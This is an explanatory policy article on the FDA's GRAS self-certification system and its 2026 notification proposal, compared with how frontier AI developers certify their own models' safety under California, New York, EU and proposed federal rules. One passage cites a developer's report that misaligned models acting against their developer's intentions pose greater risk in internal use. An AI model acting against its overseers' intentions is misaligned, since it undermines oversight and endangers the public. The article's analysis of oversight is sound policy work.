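# The FDA's "Generally Recognized as Safe" Rule and the Case Against AI Self-Certification

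## How can a food company decide for itself that an ingredient is safe, and is that about to change?

"Generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) is a legal status in United States food law. An ingredient with that status needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates most of the country's food. Since 1958, companies have been able to conclude for themselves that an ingredient qualifies. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable AI models also largely decide whether their own models are safe to release. GRAS provides an almost seventy-year record of a regulator leaving that kind of decision to the seller. In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring food companies to report their conclusions to it, but they would not have to wait for an answer.

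### What Congress exempted in 1958

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 defined a food additive broadly, as any substance whose intended use "results or may be reasonably expected to result", directly or indirectly, in the substance becoming part of a food or otherwise affecting the food's characteristics. *Food Additives and GRAS Substances* (2026), a Congressional Research Service legal overview for members of Congress, explains that the manufacturer must show a reasonable certainty that the additive will do no harm under its intended conditions of use, and that the FDA must issue a regulation approving that use. Without the regulation, the law treats food containing the additive as adulterated, and nobody may lawfully ship it across state lines.

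Read literally, that definition includes salt and vinegar. Congress avoided this by exempting any substance whose intended use is generally recognized as safe among "experts qualified by scientific training and experience to evaluate its safety". A GRAS substance is not a food additive, so it does not need approval as one. The experts may base their view on common use in food before January 1, 1958, or on what the statute calls scientific procedures. A new ingredient can qualify only through scientific procedures.

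On paper, a GRAS ingredient has to meet a higher standard than a food additive. Under the regulations summarized in FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a conclusion based on scientific procedures requires the same quantity and quality of evidence as the approval of a food additive, and experts must also generally accept that the ingredient is safe. The evidence must ordinarily be published so that experts can read it, and unpublished studies may only corroborate it. Courts require general recognition among experts, though not unanimity. But the exemption removes the requirement that anyone outside the company check whether the ingredient meets this standard.

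GRAS status also depends on how a substance is used. The FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola drinks, for example, but has told manufacturers that caffeine in alcoholic malt beverages is an unsafe food additive.

### One ingredient, three routes

Suppose a company extracts a new fiber from seaweed and wants to put it in breakfast cereal. Nobody ate the fiber before 1958, so the company needs scientific evidence on how much of it people would eat, what the body does with it, and whether larger doses are harmful. Once it has that evidence, the company has three ways to bring the fiber to market.

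The company can file a food additive petition, a formal request for approval. It sends its studies to the FDA, which judges them. The company may sell the cereal only after the agency issues a regulation allowing the fiber in it. This is premarket approval in the full sense, because any delay by the FDA keeps the cereal off the market.

Alternatively, the company may decide, often with a panel of experts it has convened, that its evidence already meets the GRAS standard, and send the FDA a GRAS notice explaining why. The FDA then reviews the company's reasoning. Under current rules it has 180 days to reply and may take another 90. If it is satisfied, it sends a "no questions letter", which means that it has no questions at present about the company's conclusion, not that it has approved the ingredient. If the notice does not support the conclusion, the FDA sends an "insufficient basis letter".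 The agency keeps a public inventory of notices, so outside scientists can review them too. The company may sell the cereal throughout, because the fiber's legal status depends on expert opinion and not on the FDA's letter.

A company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice. The agency then sends a letter granting the request and makes no finding on whether the use is GRAS. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis that accompanies the 2026 proposal, gives the outcomes of all 1,309 human and animal food notices that the agency filed between February 1998 and March 2025. Ninety-four were still pending. Of the rest, 961 ended in a no questions letter, 231 in a withdrawal and 23 in a finding of insufficient basis.

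Those counts don't show why companies withdrew, and a company may withdraw because it wants to run another study. But after withdrawing, the company can still keep selling the substance based on its own conclusion that the substance is safe, even if FDA scientists have raised concerns. The FDA now cites this as one reason for changing the rules.

The company's last option is to send the FDA nothing. It writes up its conclusion, keeps the document on file and sells the cereal. This is called GRAS self-determination, or self-affirmation, and the company alone decides whether the fiber qualifies. The main studies should be public, because general recognition depends on that, but the company doesn't have to tell anyone which studies it relied on or that it is using the fiber on this legal basis. The FDA may never learn that the company reached a conclusion.

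The remaining check is post-market review, in which the FDA examines a substance already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA asked the manufacturers of the caffeinated malt drinks to support their GRAS conclusions, disagreed with what it received, and threatened to seize the drinks unless the companies stopped making them. So a self-determination is not legally final, and a company that gets it wrong is selling adulterated food. But the FDA can act only against substances it knows about, and it concedes in its economic analysis that it may discover the need to act "only after a public health concern emerges".

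### From affirmation to notification

In 1969 the FDA removed cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, from its list of GRAS substances after a study linked the sweetener to bladder tumors in rats. President Nixon then ordered a review of the other substances on the list, and a committee of outside scientists worked through them during the 1970s. In the same period the FDA set up a procedure called GRAS affirmation, which for a time let companies petition the agency to agree that a use was GRAS. If the agency agreed, it issued a regulation saying so. Companies could still decide for themselves without petitioning.

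In FDA (1997), the agency proposed replacing affirmation with notification. It would stop ruling on whether a use was GRAS and ask only whether a company's notice gave a sufficient basis for that conclusion, and whether the notice or anything else known to the agency raised doubts. The change was part of the Clinton administration's program for "reinventing" regulation and was meant to free staff for the questions that mattered most to public health. The FDA began filing notices under an interim program in 1998 but did not finish the rule until August 2016, six years after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the system in a report.

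During the 2016 rulemaking, some commenters asked the FDA to make notices mandatory because they feared that dangerous substances could enter the food supply without the agency knowing. The FDA declined, saying it "lack[s] express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices". It pointed out that Congress had deliberately kept GRAS substances out of the approval system. As for whether it had *implied* authority, the agency promised only to consider the comments in any later action.

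Two nonprofit groups, the Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund, sued the FDA, arguing that the voluntary system failed to ensure safe food, which the statute requires, and that the agency had unlawfully handed its duty to the companies. In *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra* (2021), a federal district court in New York ruled for the FDA on every point, and the groups did not appeal.

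The court decided only that the FDA could reasonably read the law as not *requiring* it to demand notices. It applied *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The court based its finding on the exemption itself, the agency's limited resources, its consistent practice and Congress's silence for more than sixty years. It did not decide whether the law *permits* the FDA to demand notices. The judge did identify one provision that might give the agency that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The FDA is now relying on that provision.

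### The August 2026 proposal

In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would make notices compulsory. The agency published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), in the Federal Register on August 11, 2026, under docket number FDA-2025-N-3262. The comment period closes on December 9, 2026. Notices remain voluntary until the FDA issues a final rule.

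The proposal would require anyone who markets a substance as GRAS to send the FDA a notice, unless an exception applies. Latham & Watkins quotes the FDA as writing that the rule "does not establish a premarket review program" and that a company may introduce a new use "before submitting a GRAS notice". This is weaker than the requirement Perrone (2026) described for the Associated Press, which was to notify regulators before introducing new ingredients.

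In the seaweed fiber example, the company concludes that the fiber is safe and starts selling the cereal. It must send the FDA a notice, but the proposal sets no deadline counted from the first sale. Once the notice arrives, the FDA has 45 days to decide whether it is complete enough to file, because only a filed notice satisfies the requirement. The agency then has 180 days to evaluate the notice and may extend that period twice, by 90 days each. If the FDA uses all of this time, the company gets a response 405 days after sending the notice, and the cereal stays on sale throughout.

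Under the proposed rule, a company could no longer withdraw its notice and legally sell the ingredient anyway, at least if the ingredient is new, because a company has not met its obligation to notify if the FDA ceases to evaluate the notice. Hahn, Fawell and Hannah (2026), in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement*, point out that a company that receives an insufficient basis letter has met that obligation, and that the letter does not by itself take the product off the market. But the FDA would count the letter as evidence that the substance is an unapproved additive, and could follow it with a warning letter or a seizure.

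Hahn and colleagues found nothing in the proposal that makes a company's failure to notify the FDA a prohibited act or the food adulterated. The FDA would treat the failure as "a factor" when it chooses which substances to review. That is a weak sanction against the companies for which the rule is most needed, since the agency cannot easily prioritize an ingredient it has never heard of.

Seven exceptions cut the duty down. No notice would be necessary where:

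- a no questions letter already covers the use, including a letter sent to another manufacturer;
- FDA regulations already list or affirm the use as GRAS;
- the ingredient is a natural food that Americans widely ate before 1958, with only conventional processing;
- the FDA has considered the use in another established review process and has publicly recommended that no notice is needed;
- the company holds an effective notification for a food contact substance, such as a packaging material;
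- the use falls under a "threshold of regulation" exemption for very small exposures;
- the ingredient was already on the market and the company has used a streamlined route, described below.

Flavorings have no separate exception, but a trade group, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, has long run an expert panel that declares them GRAS.

The FDA wants to widen the threshold-of-regulation exemption, which now covers food contact substances that migrate into the diet at no more than 0.5 parts per billion. The proposal would extend the exemption to substances added directly to food. It would also restate the limit as 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, which is about the same for an adult. Both limits work out to 1.5 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person who consumes three kilograms of food and drink daily. A company would still need a favorable FDA review to use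 the exemption.

Ingredients already on sale would face much lighter requirements. A company could file a streamlined submission with its name, the substance, the foods and levels of use, and proof that the substance was on the market before the rule took effect. It would not have to send safety data or explain its GRAS conclusion. The FDA would post the entry on a public list, with a statement that posting does not mean the agency has reviewed it, and could then ask questions or demand a full notice or a petition. A company could not file this way for a use that has received an insufficient basis letter, though it apparently could for a use whose notice it once withdrew, provided it gives the old notice's number.

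The streamlined route would close one year after the final rule takes effect. Hahn and colleagues and Latham & Watkins, who both go through the proposed provisions section by section, give this timing, and the FDA's economic analysis refers to "the proposed 1 year." The Congressional Research Service says the route would close on the effective date, but that date determines which ingredients qualify, not when filing ends. Full notices would be due 18 months after the effective date.

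The FDA is more lenient with old ingredients because it believes that full notices for every existing use would probably overburden its staff. It expects about 6,740 short forms for these ingredients, with a range from 2,740 to 13,740 because nobody knows how many self-determined ingredients exist. It allows roughly 11 hours to check each form for posting. For new ingredients, it expects about 99 full notices a year on top of the past average of about 50, and allows 63 hours to review each. The agency estimates the annualized cost of the whole rule at $10.5 million and says it lacks the data to quantify the benefits.

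### Too weak, or beyond the FDA's powers?

Consumer advocates think the proposal would change little. In *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026), Consumer Reports objected that companies could still keep safety data secret as confidential business information, and called the wider threshold exemption a "dangerous expansion" based on an unsupported assumption about low doses. If qualified experts cannot see the data, it is hard to see how they could generally recognize an ingredient as safe. The FDA would require a company that relies on non-public safety data to explain how its conclusion can stand without them. This would put the problem on record, but outsiders still could not read the data.

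Whether "mirage" is fair depends on the ingredient. For a new one, the change would be considerable, because the FDA and the public would get a file that they may never see today, and the company could no longer avoid a finding by withdrawing its notice. For ingredients people already eat, the FDA would get only a name and a list of uses. In both cases, the company would still make the first safety judgment and decide when to start selling.

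Others, including a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, support a disclosure rule only if it gives the FDA no veto. The agency's proposal is close to this.

The harder problem may be legal. The FDA argues that the statute lets it propose additive regulations on its own initiative, that it cannot do so for substances it has never heard of, and that its general power to make rules for "efficient enforcement" fills the gap. In 2021 a court would have asked only whether this reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024, so judges will now decide the statute's best reading themselves. They may still give an agency's view some weight if it is persuasive, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may give less to a view that contradicts the agency's earlier one. Latham & Watkins adds that an agency changing its position must acknowledge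 the change, give reasons for it, and consider those who relied on the old position.

The 2016 statement will certainly come up in any lawsuit, but it hurts the FDA less than a flat denial of power would have. The agency has changed its position only in part, because it had disclaimed only *express* authority, left implied authority open, and told the *Becerra* court that it might have implied authority.

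An opponent could also argue that compulsory notices amount to premarket review, which Congress ruled out for GRAS substances. The FDA's best defense is that the rule includes no waiting period or veto, though their absence disappoints Consumer Reports. Adding them would protect the public better but would very likely exceed what the statute allows. Latham & Watkins concludes that abolishing the GRAS route would probably take an act of Congress, and Kennedy's department says it wants to work with Congress to close the "loophole" completely. Four bills on GRAS or food ingredients were before Congress in October 2026.

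In April, New York became the first state to approve its own mandatory notification system for companies that have not disclosed their safety data to the FDA, according to Packaging Dive. The federal proposal would not expressly override such laws. Americans for Ingredient Transparency, a group that large food manufacturers formed to fight state ingredient laws, is now asking Congress to act as well and to give the FDA the resources to carry out the new rule.

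## What did auditors and critics find wrong with it, and how strong is their evidence?

In February 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Food Safety*, an audit of GRAS that much of the later criticism builds on. The auditors reviewed all 274 notices that companies sent the FDA from 1998 through 2008, and 11 citizen petitions about GRAS substances from 2004 through 2008. They also interviewed FDA officials, companies, consumer groups and academics. They concluded that the FDA's oversight "does not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations". This finding was about procedure, and the auditors did not test ingredients or try to count people harmed.

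### What the auditors found in 2010

The FDA reviewed the notices that companies chose to send and knew little about other GRAS determinations. One international food company told the auditors that it made about five determinations a year without notifying the agency, usually for new uses of substances already considered GRAS in other foods. The FDA acknowledged that its database, Everything Added to Food in the United States, was incomplete, and officials could not estimate how many determinations they were missing. They said they were not very concerned, because GRAS substances generally pose little risk and the law makes companies responsible for the decision. That reasoning is circular for an ingredient the FDA has never seen, because the risk is low only if the company judged it correctly.

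GAO found an example at the Environmental Protection Agency that suggests voluntary reporting can miss many products. The agency had asked makers of engineered nanomaterials, which are built at a scale of billionths of a meter, to describe their products. By September 2008 it had received reports on 106 materials, while outside databases listed thousands on sale. Food companies may report a larger share of their ingredients, because the firms that buy them often want to see an FDA letter.

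The agency had also done little checking of its own. In 1997 it announced it would audit companies' GRAS files at random, but by 2010 it had audited none. The scientists who reviewed the GRAS list after the cyclamate ban had examined 422 substances and questioned the safety of 35. Almost thirty years later, the FDA had affirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS, had issued no regulation on the other 18, and could not readily explain why. It had decided one of the 11 citizen petitions.

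One of the undecided petitions, filed in 2004, concerned partially hydrogenated oils, a major source of trans fat. The FDA withdrew their GRAS status in 2015 and said that removing them "could prevent thousands of heart attacks and deaths each year", according to *Almost all new food chemicals greenlighted by industry, not the FDA* (2025), an analysis by the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization. No other case in this section involves nearly as much harm. The failure was that nobody reconsidered an old judgment for decades. Secrecy played no part, because food makers had used the oils openly since the 1940s, and a duty to report new ingredients would not have fixed the problem.

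The FDA blamed a lack of staff and money, with some reason. It met its 180-day target for 79 percent of the notices it completed from 1998 through 2004, but for only 44 percent from 2005 through 2008, though it received only about 25 notices a year on average. Based on the FDA's latest estimate of review time, fully reviewing all the existing ingredients it expects companies to report would take about 425,000 hours, or 200 years of one person's work. But GAO wanted companies to supply basic information, such as each substance's name and intended uses, and had not asked for full reviews.

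That was one of six recommendations. GAO has since tracked what became of them:

| GAO asked the FDA to | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic information on every GRAS determination | The health department said in April 2025 that it was pursuing a rule | Open |
| Reduce conflicts of interest | The FDA issued guidance on expert panels in December 2022 | Implemented |
| Monitor determinations, by random audits or otherwise | The FDA issued guidance on documentation in November 2017 | Implemented |
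| Finish the 1997 rule | The FDA did so in August 2016 | Implemented |
| Reconsider GRAS substances systematically | The health department gave the same answer in April 2025 | Open |
| Address engineered nanomaterials | The FDA issued guidance in June 2014 | Implemented |

GAO's label "implemented" overstates what the FDA did on some recommendations. GAO suggested audits but accepted advice on record-keeping instead. It also asked for GRAS notices to include information about panelists' independence, and it closed that recommendation even though the FDA had decided not to require the information.

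In 2010, the FDA objected mainly that basic information would not be enough. It feared that people would think it had checked an ingredient because the name was on its website, and said it could oversee ingredients better if manufacturers had to send scientific evidence before selling anything new. GAO thought a disclaimer would prevent the misunderstanding. The 2026 proposal follows GAO on this point for ingredients already on sale. For new ones, it asks for less than the FDA wanted in 2010, because a company could still sell first.

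### Who makes the safety decision

In a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Tom Neltner, Maricel Maffini and colleagues examined who had made 451 safety determinations that companies submitted to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Pew Charitable Trusts, where three of the researchers worked, summarized the results in *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). An employee of the manufacturer made 22 percent of the determinations, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made another 13 percent. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer's side made 64 percent. Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people.

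The FDA has conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff and advisory committees. GAO found no such rules for company panels, and an official at one consulting firm acknowledged that the firm did not ask its experts about their investments. The 2022 guidance later addressed panels but left out companies that do not convene one. *Out of balance*, a 2023 follow-up to the *JAMA* study, reported that up to 39 percent of the safety decisions rested on the opinion of an employee of the manufacturer.

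One critic replied in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* that the authors "should be pleased" to find such a distinguished toxicologist on so many panels. He has a point, because food scientists told GAO that few people are qualified for this work, so a company that wants a good toxicologist will often end up with a familiar one. A conflict of interest also does not show that an ingredient is harmful. The study counted who made the decisions but did not have disinterested toxicologists repeat them, so it does not show how often bias changed the answer.

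FDA scientists' reviews of the companies' reasoning provide a rougher test. Of the 268 notices in GAO's sample that the agency had finished with, 16 failed and companies withdrew 41, about one in five in total. The FDA's figures through March 2025 give almost the same share. A withdrawal doesn't always mean the reasoning was weak, and companies later resubmitted 16 notices they had withdrawn. But the count leaves out any company that dropped its plans after an informal meeting with the FDA. It also includes only determinations that companies were willing to show a regulator. The ones they keep to themselves are plausibly weaker, but nobody has measured this.

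Defenders of self-determination say that it does not lower the standard. IFIC's *Generally Recognized As Safe GRAS Backgrounder*, from an industry-backed group, and Food Safety Magazine both correctly point out that every ingredient must meet the legal standard. But the companies behind that one notice in five had also concluded that they met it. EWG cites a 2020 review of some 900 notices, which found that only one considered the combined effect of similar chemicals in the diet, although the rules require it. This finding also reflects badly on the FDA, which had no questions about most of the notices it reviewed.

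EWG's *Secret GRAS* describes a company that withdrew a GRAS notice but still sells its product for use in food. Quincy Biosciences makes Prevagen, a memory supplement containing a jellyfish protein. The FDA rejected the company's safety case for the protein as a supplement ingredient in 2008 and again in 2012. In 2015 Quincy sent the agency a GRAS notice for using the protein in foods such as protein shakes, and included 2,200 reports of ill effects. After the FDA asked questions, the company withdrew the notice. It now describes Prevagen as self-affirmed GRAS and sells it for use in shakes. The reports don't prove that the protein made anyone ill, but it is hard to see a basis for calling it generally recognized as safe.

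Company experts can also work under stricter rules. GAO described the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association's panel as eight academics who fill in financial disclosure forms and do not know which company submitted a substance. The association reports its conclusions to the FDA and had reached more than 2,600 by 2009. Even so, EWG points to seven flavorings that the panel had judged safe and that the government banned as carcinogens in 2018, after EWG and other groups petitioned.

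### Counting what companies need not report

Neltner and Maffini (2014) wrote *Generally Recognized as Secret* for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The report identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that "appear to be marketed as GRAS" based on safety determinations the companies had not disclosed. NRDC was right to hedge, and the FDA already knew about some of the chemicals. Itzkoff (2014), in *NRDC Issues Report Critical of GRAS Self-Determinations and CSPI Joins in Criticism*, pointed out that the total includes chemicals whose makers had notified the agency and then withdrawn their notices. Other lawyers were harsher. FDA Law Blog's *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS* used the report as the first example in a series on "unwarranted assumptions, erroneous analyses, and factual misrepresentations" by critics of the system.

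EWG's best-known figure, that industry introduced nearly 99 percent of new food chemicals "without federal safety review", is easy to misread. The group counted filings from January 2000 to May 2025 and found 863 original GRAS notices for new substances and 10 food additive petitions. Companies sent all 863 notices to the FDA, whose scientists review them. EWG itself says the count leaves out substances companies never reported to the agency, but QA magazine reported the 99 percent as the share that came through self-affirmation.

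The comparison does show that companies have almost stopped seeking formal approval. They nearly always take the route that does not require them to wait for an answer. In the last decade of the count, they filed only one petition for a new substance, a mushroom powder containing vitamin D2.

EWG's later count of 111 substances better reflects undisclosed determinations. The group collected company press releases and trade news about "self-affirmed" ingredients, added a consulting firm's database, and removed whatever it found in the FDA's inventory or regulations. The count shows that undisclosed determinations exist, but 111 is probably far too low because the method misses companies that did not advertise. It does not measure danger, and EWG states that being on the list does not make a substance harmful.

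EWG also found 49 of the substances on the labels of thousands of products, but that figure could be too high because a product that lists "green tea extract" may contain a version that another company did report.

These reports are not fully independent. Maffini co-wrote the *JAMA* study, the NRDC report and the EWG list, so the critics, like the members of the expert panels, come from a small group.

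*Regulation of Added Substances in the Food Supply* (Pomeranz, Broad Leib and Mozaffarian, 2024), published in the *American Journal of Public Health*, largely repeats the charges GAO made fourteen years earlier, that industry regulates itself using data the FDA never sees and that the agency has no formal way of reviewing what is already in food. The FDA replied that it strongly encourages companies to send notices and evaluates about 75 a year, according to CHLPI (2024), on the site of a Harvard health law center. That is three times the rate GAO found, but it does not show how many companies send no notices.

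### Tara flour

Between April 28 and June 17, 2022, Daily Harvest distributed about 28,000 units of a frozen lentil and leek product containing tara flour, which is made from the seed of the tara plant. The company recalled the product on June 17 after customers complained of stomach illness and liver trouble. By October 21, the FDA had received 393 reports of illness, including 133 hospitalizations, and no reports of deaths, according to its *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022). Daily Harvest's investigation identified tara flour as a possible cause. EWG says the flour's makers had never sent the FDA a notice.

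On May 15, 2024, almost 23 months after the recall, the FDA concluded that tara flour does not meet the GRAS standard and is an unapproved food additive, because there was too little data on its use in food and no history of safe use (FDA, 2024). It had also set up screening for the flour at ports. By then it knew of no product made in the United States that contained the flour. Customers had found the problem and the company had removed the product long before the FDA ruled on the ingredient.

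Maffini told QA magazine that the episode "is proof that the GRAS loophole is a public health hazard". That goes too far, because the FDA said in the same announcement that it had "found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak". The flour may still have caused it, but nobody has shown that it was responsible for the illnesses in the 393 reports.

The case is stronger that a company put the flour into a nationally distributed product without enough evidence of its safety, whatever made the customers ill. National Law Review summarizes the FDA's finding that little information existed on the flour's composition or effects. If so, experts could not have generally recognized it as safe. A reviewer who had asked for the studies before the sale would have seen how few there were.

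### Caffeinated alcoholic drinks

Caffeine was a familiar ingredient, and the drinks were easy to find in convenience stores. On September 25, 2009, a group of state attorneys general and the San Francisco city attorney urged the FDA to examine the drinks, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Manufacturers have 30 days to prove the caffeine in their products* (2009). On November 13 the agency wrote to nearly 30 manufacturers and gave them 30 days to show that this use of caffeine was GRAS.

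One manufacturer responded with a full GRAS notice, which *FDA and FTC Target Caffeinated Alcoholic Malt Beverages* (Carvajal and McColl, 2010) describes. A panel of independent experts had agreed that caffeine was safe in alcoholic drinks at up to 200 parts per million, mainly on the usual toxicological evidence about how the body handles caffeine and whether it causes cancer or birth defects. The FDA objected that most of these studies tested caffeine without alcohol. It was worried about how people behave when they consume the two together, which the notice covered only briefly.

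FDA's *Caffeinated Alcoholic Beverages* (2010) records that the agency warned four companies on November 17, 2010, that it might seize their drinks. All four soon told the agency that they had stopped making or shipping the drinks, one of them before the letters went out. According to FDA's *Update on Caffeinated Alcoholic Beverages* (2010), the makers of Four Loko and Joose, two of the drinks, expected to have them off the shelves by December 13.

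This is good evidence for the defense that the FDA can act after a product is on sale. Once it sent the warnings, it needed less than four weeks and no new law. But it sent them almost fourteen months after the attorneys general wrote, and the drinks stayed on sale while the agency considered whether their makers had a case.

Food and drug lawyers Carvajal and McColl thought the FDA had changed the test. They argued that neither the statute nor the regulations made clear that a safety evaluation must cover behavior, and that companies would now be unsure what to study. That uncertainty was real. But GRAS status depends on the use, and an evaluation of an alcoholic drink that mostly leaves out the alcohol ignores what distinguishes that use from use in cola. The outside experts had good credentials but answered too narrow a question, and the FDA saw this only because it had asked for their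 reasoning.

### What nobody can count

There is no full list of self-determined ingredients, so nobody can say what share of them turn out to be unsafe. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) estimated that about 1,000 substances were in use without notice to the FDA, and EWG still cites an estimate of that size. The FDA's estimates for its 2026 proposal are higher, though several companies might report the same substance. The American Heart Association's *GRAS Policy Guidance* (2026) states that most companies rely on self-determination without telling the agency, which may be true but can't be confirmed from any existing record.

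The harm is just as hard to measure. GAO warned that health authorities would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace a food safety problem to one GRAS substance among the many in a product. The Daily Harvest illnesses were noticed because hundreds of people got sick within months of eating the same thing. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of liver disease over twenty years would not produce such a cluster. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the other ingredients are safe.

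## Who decides that an AI model is safe, and who cites GRAS against self-certification?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly do their own safety testing. Laws in California and New York let them decide whether to release a model but require them to publish how they decide. The European Union supervises these developers more closely, but it lets the makers of many other AI products assess themselves. Newer laws and bills would bring in outside auditors, though California's registry of auditors is not due until 2029.

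### Standards that developers write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must write, follow and publish a safety framework that explains which risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. The law is aimed at catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law lets each developer decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

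New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

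The EU has two relevant systems under its AI Act. Independent experts drafted one, a code of practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The other, called internal control, covers most AI systems that the act classes as "high-risk" because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Rules | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
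|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer; the state attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer; a state office can add rules | The developer; the office and the attorney general enforce | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | The developer, following steps in the code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
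| EU internal control | The AI Act, with European technical standards | The provider; national authorities can inspect later | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York also cut its fines by 90 percent, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

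The EU code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" decides how much risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report on the model. The developer normally also has to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office does not approve models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

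Under internal control, the provider compares its own documents and quality procedures with the act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that other EU laws already cover. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

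A less noticed part of the act is closer to GRAS. It lets a provider whose system falls into a listed category conclude that the system is not high-risk and so avoid most of the duties. As adopted in 2024, the act requires the provider to document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database, whereas a food company that concludes its ingredient is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

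A developer that writes its own standard can also weaken it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Calvin objected that the latest version of Anthropic's main safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Detailed promises may well become outdated in such a fast-moving field. But SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, not for writing a weak one, so it gives every developer a reason to promise less.

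The public also sees little about models that developers use only internally. Late amendments to SB 53 removed the risk assessments of these models from public disclosure, and the state's emergency services office now receives confidential summaries instead. This is a large gap if, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

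### The move toward outside checks

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states. In July 2026 its governor signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. As his office describes them, the laws regulate AI auditors, and neither requires a developer to hire one, so they do less than a headline such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, outside bodies that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from carrying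 out "covered" audits from that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. De Boer's article *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* also says in its title that the laws do not yet "audit a single model".

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared California would create separate rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Those requirements would place some burden on OpenAI if Congress enacted them, while supporting a registry that opens in 2029 places very little on it.

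The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outside assessors report dangerous AI models to an official who could stop them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it had not become law by late October. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization to assess them continuously. These organizations would have 72 hours to refer a serious danger to the Commerce Department. The secretary of commerce could then suspend or restrict the model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

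Developers could still release a model without waiting for permission. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and would give the new federal office no money. Anthropic's own version of the bill leaked. Mowshowitz thought the company's draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would displace.

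Even a compulsory check before release can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before its release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the center missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's staffing and tools. The FDA's missed deadlines for GRAS notices suggest this worry is realistic. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

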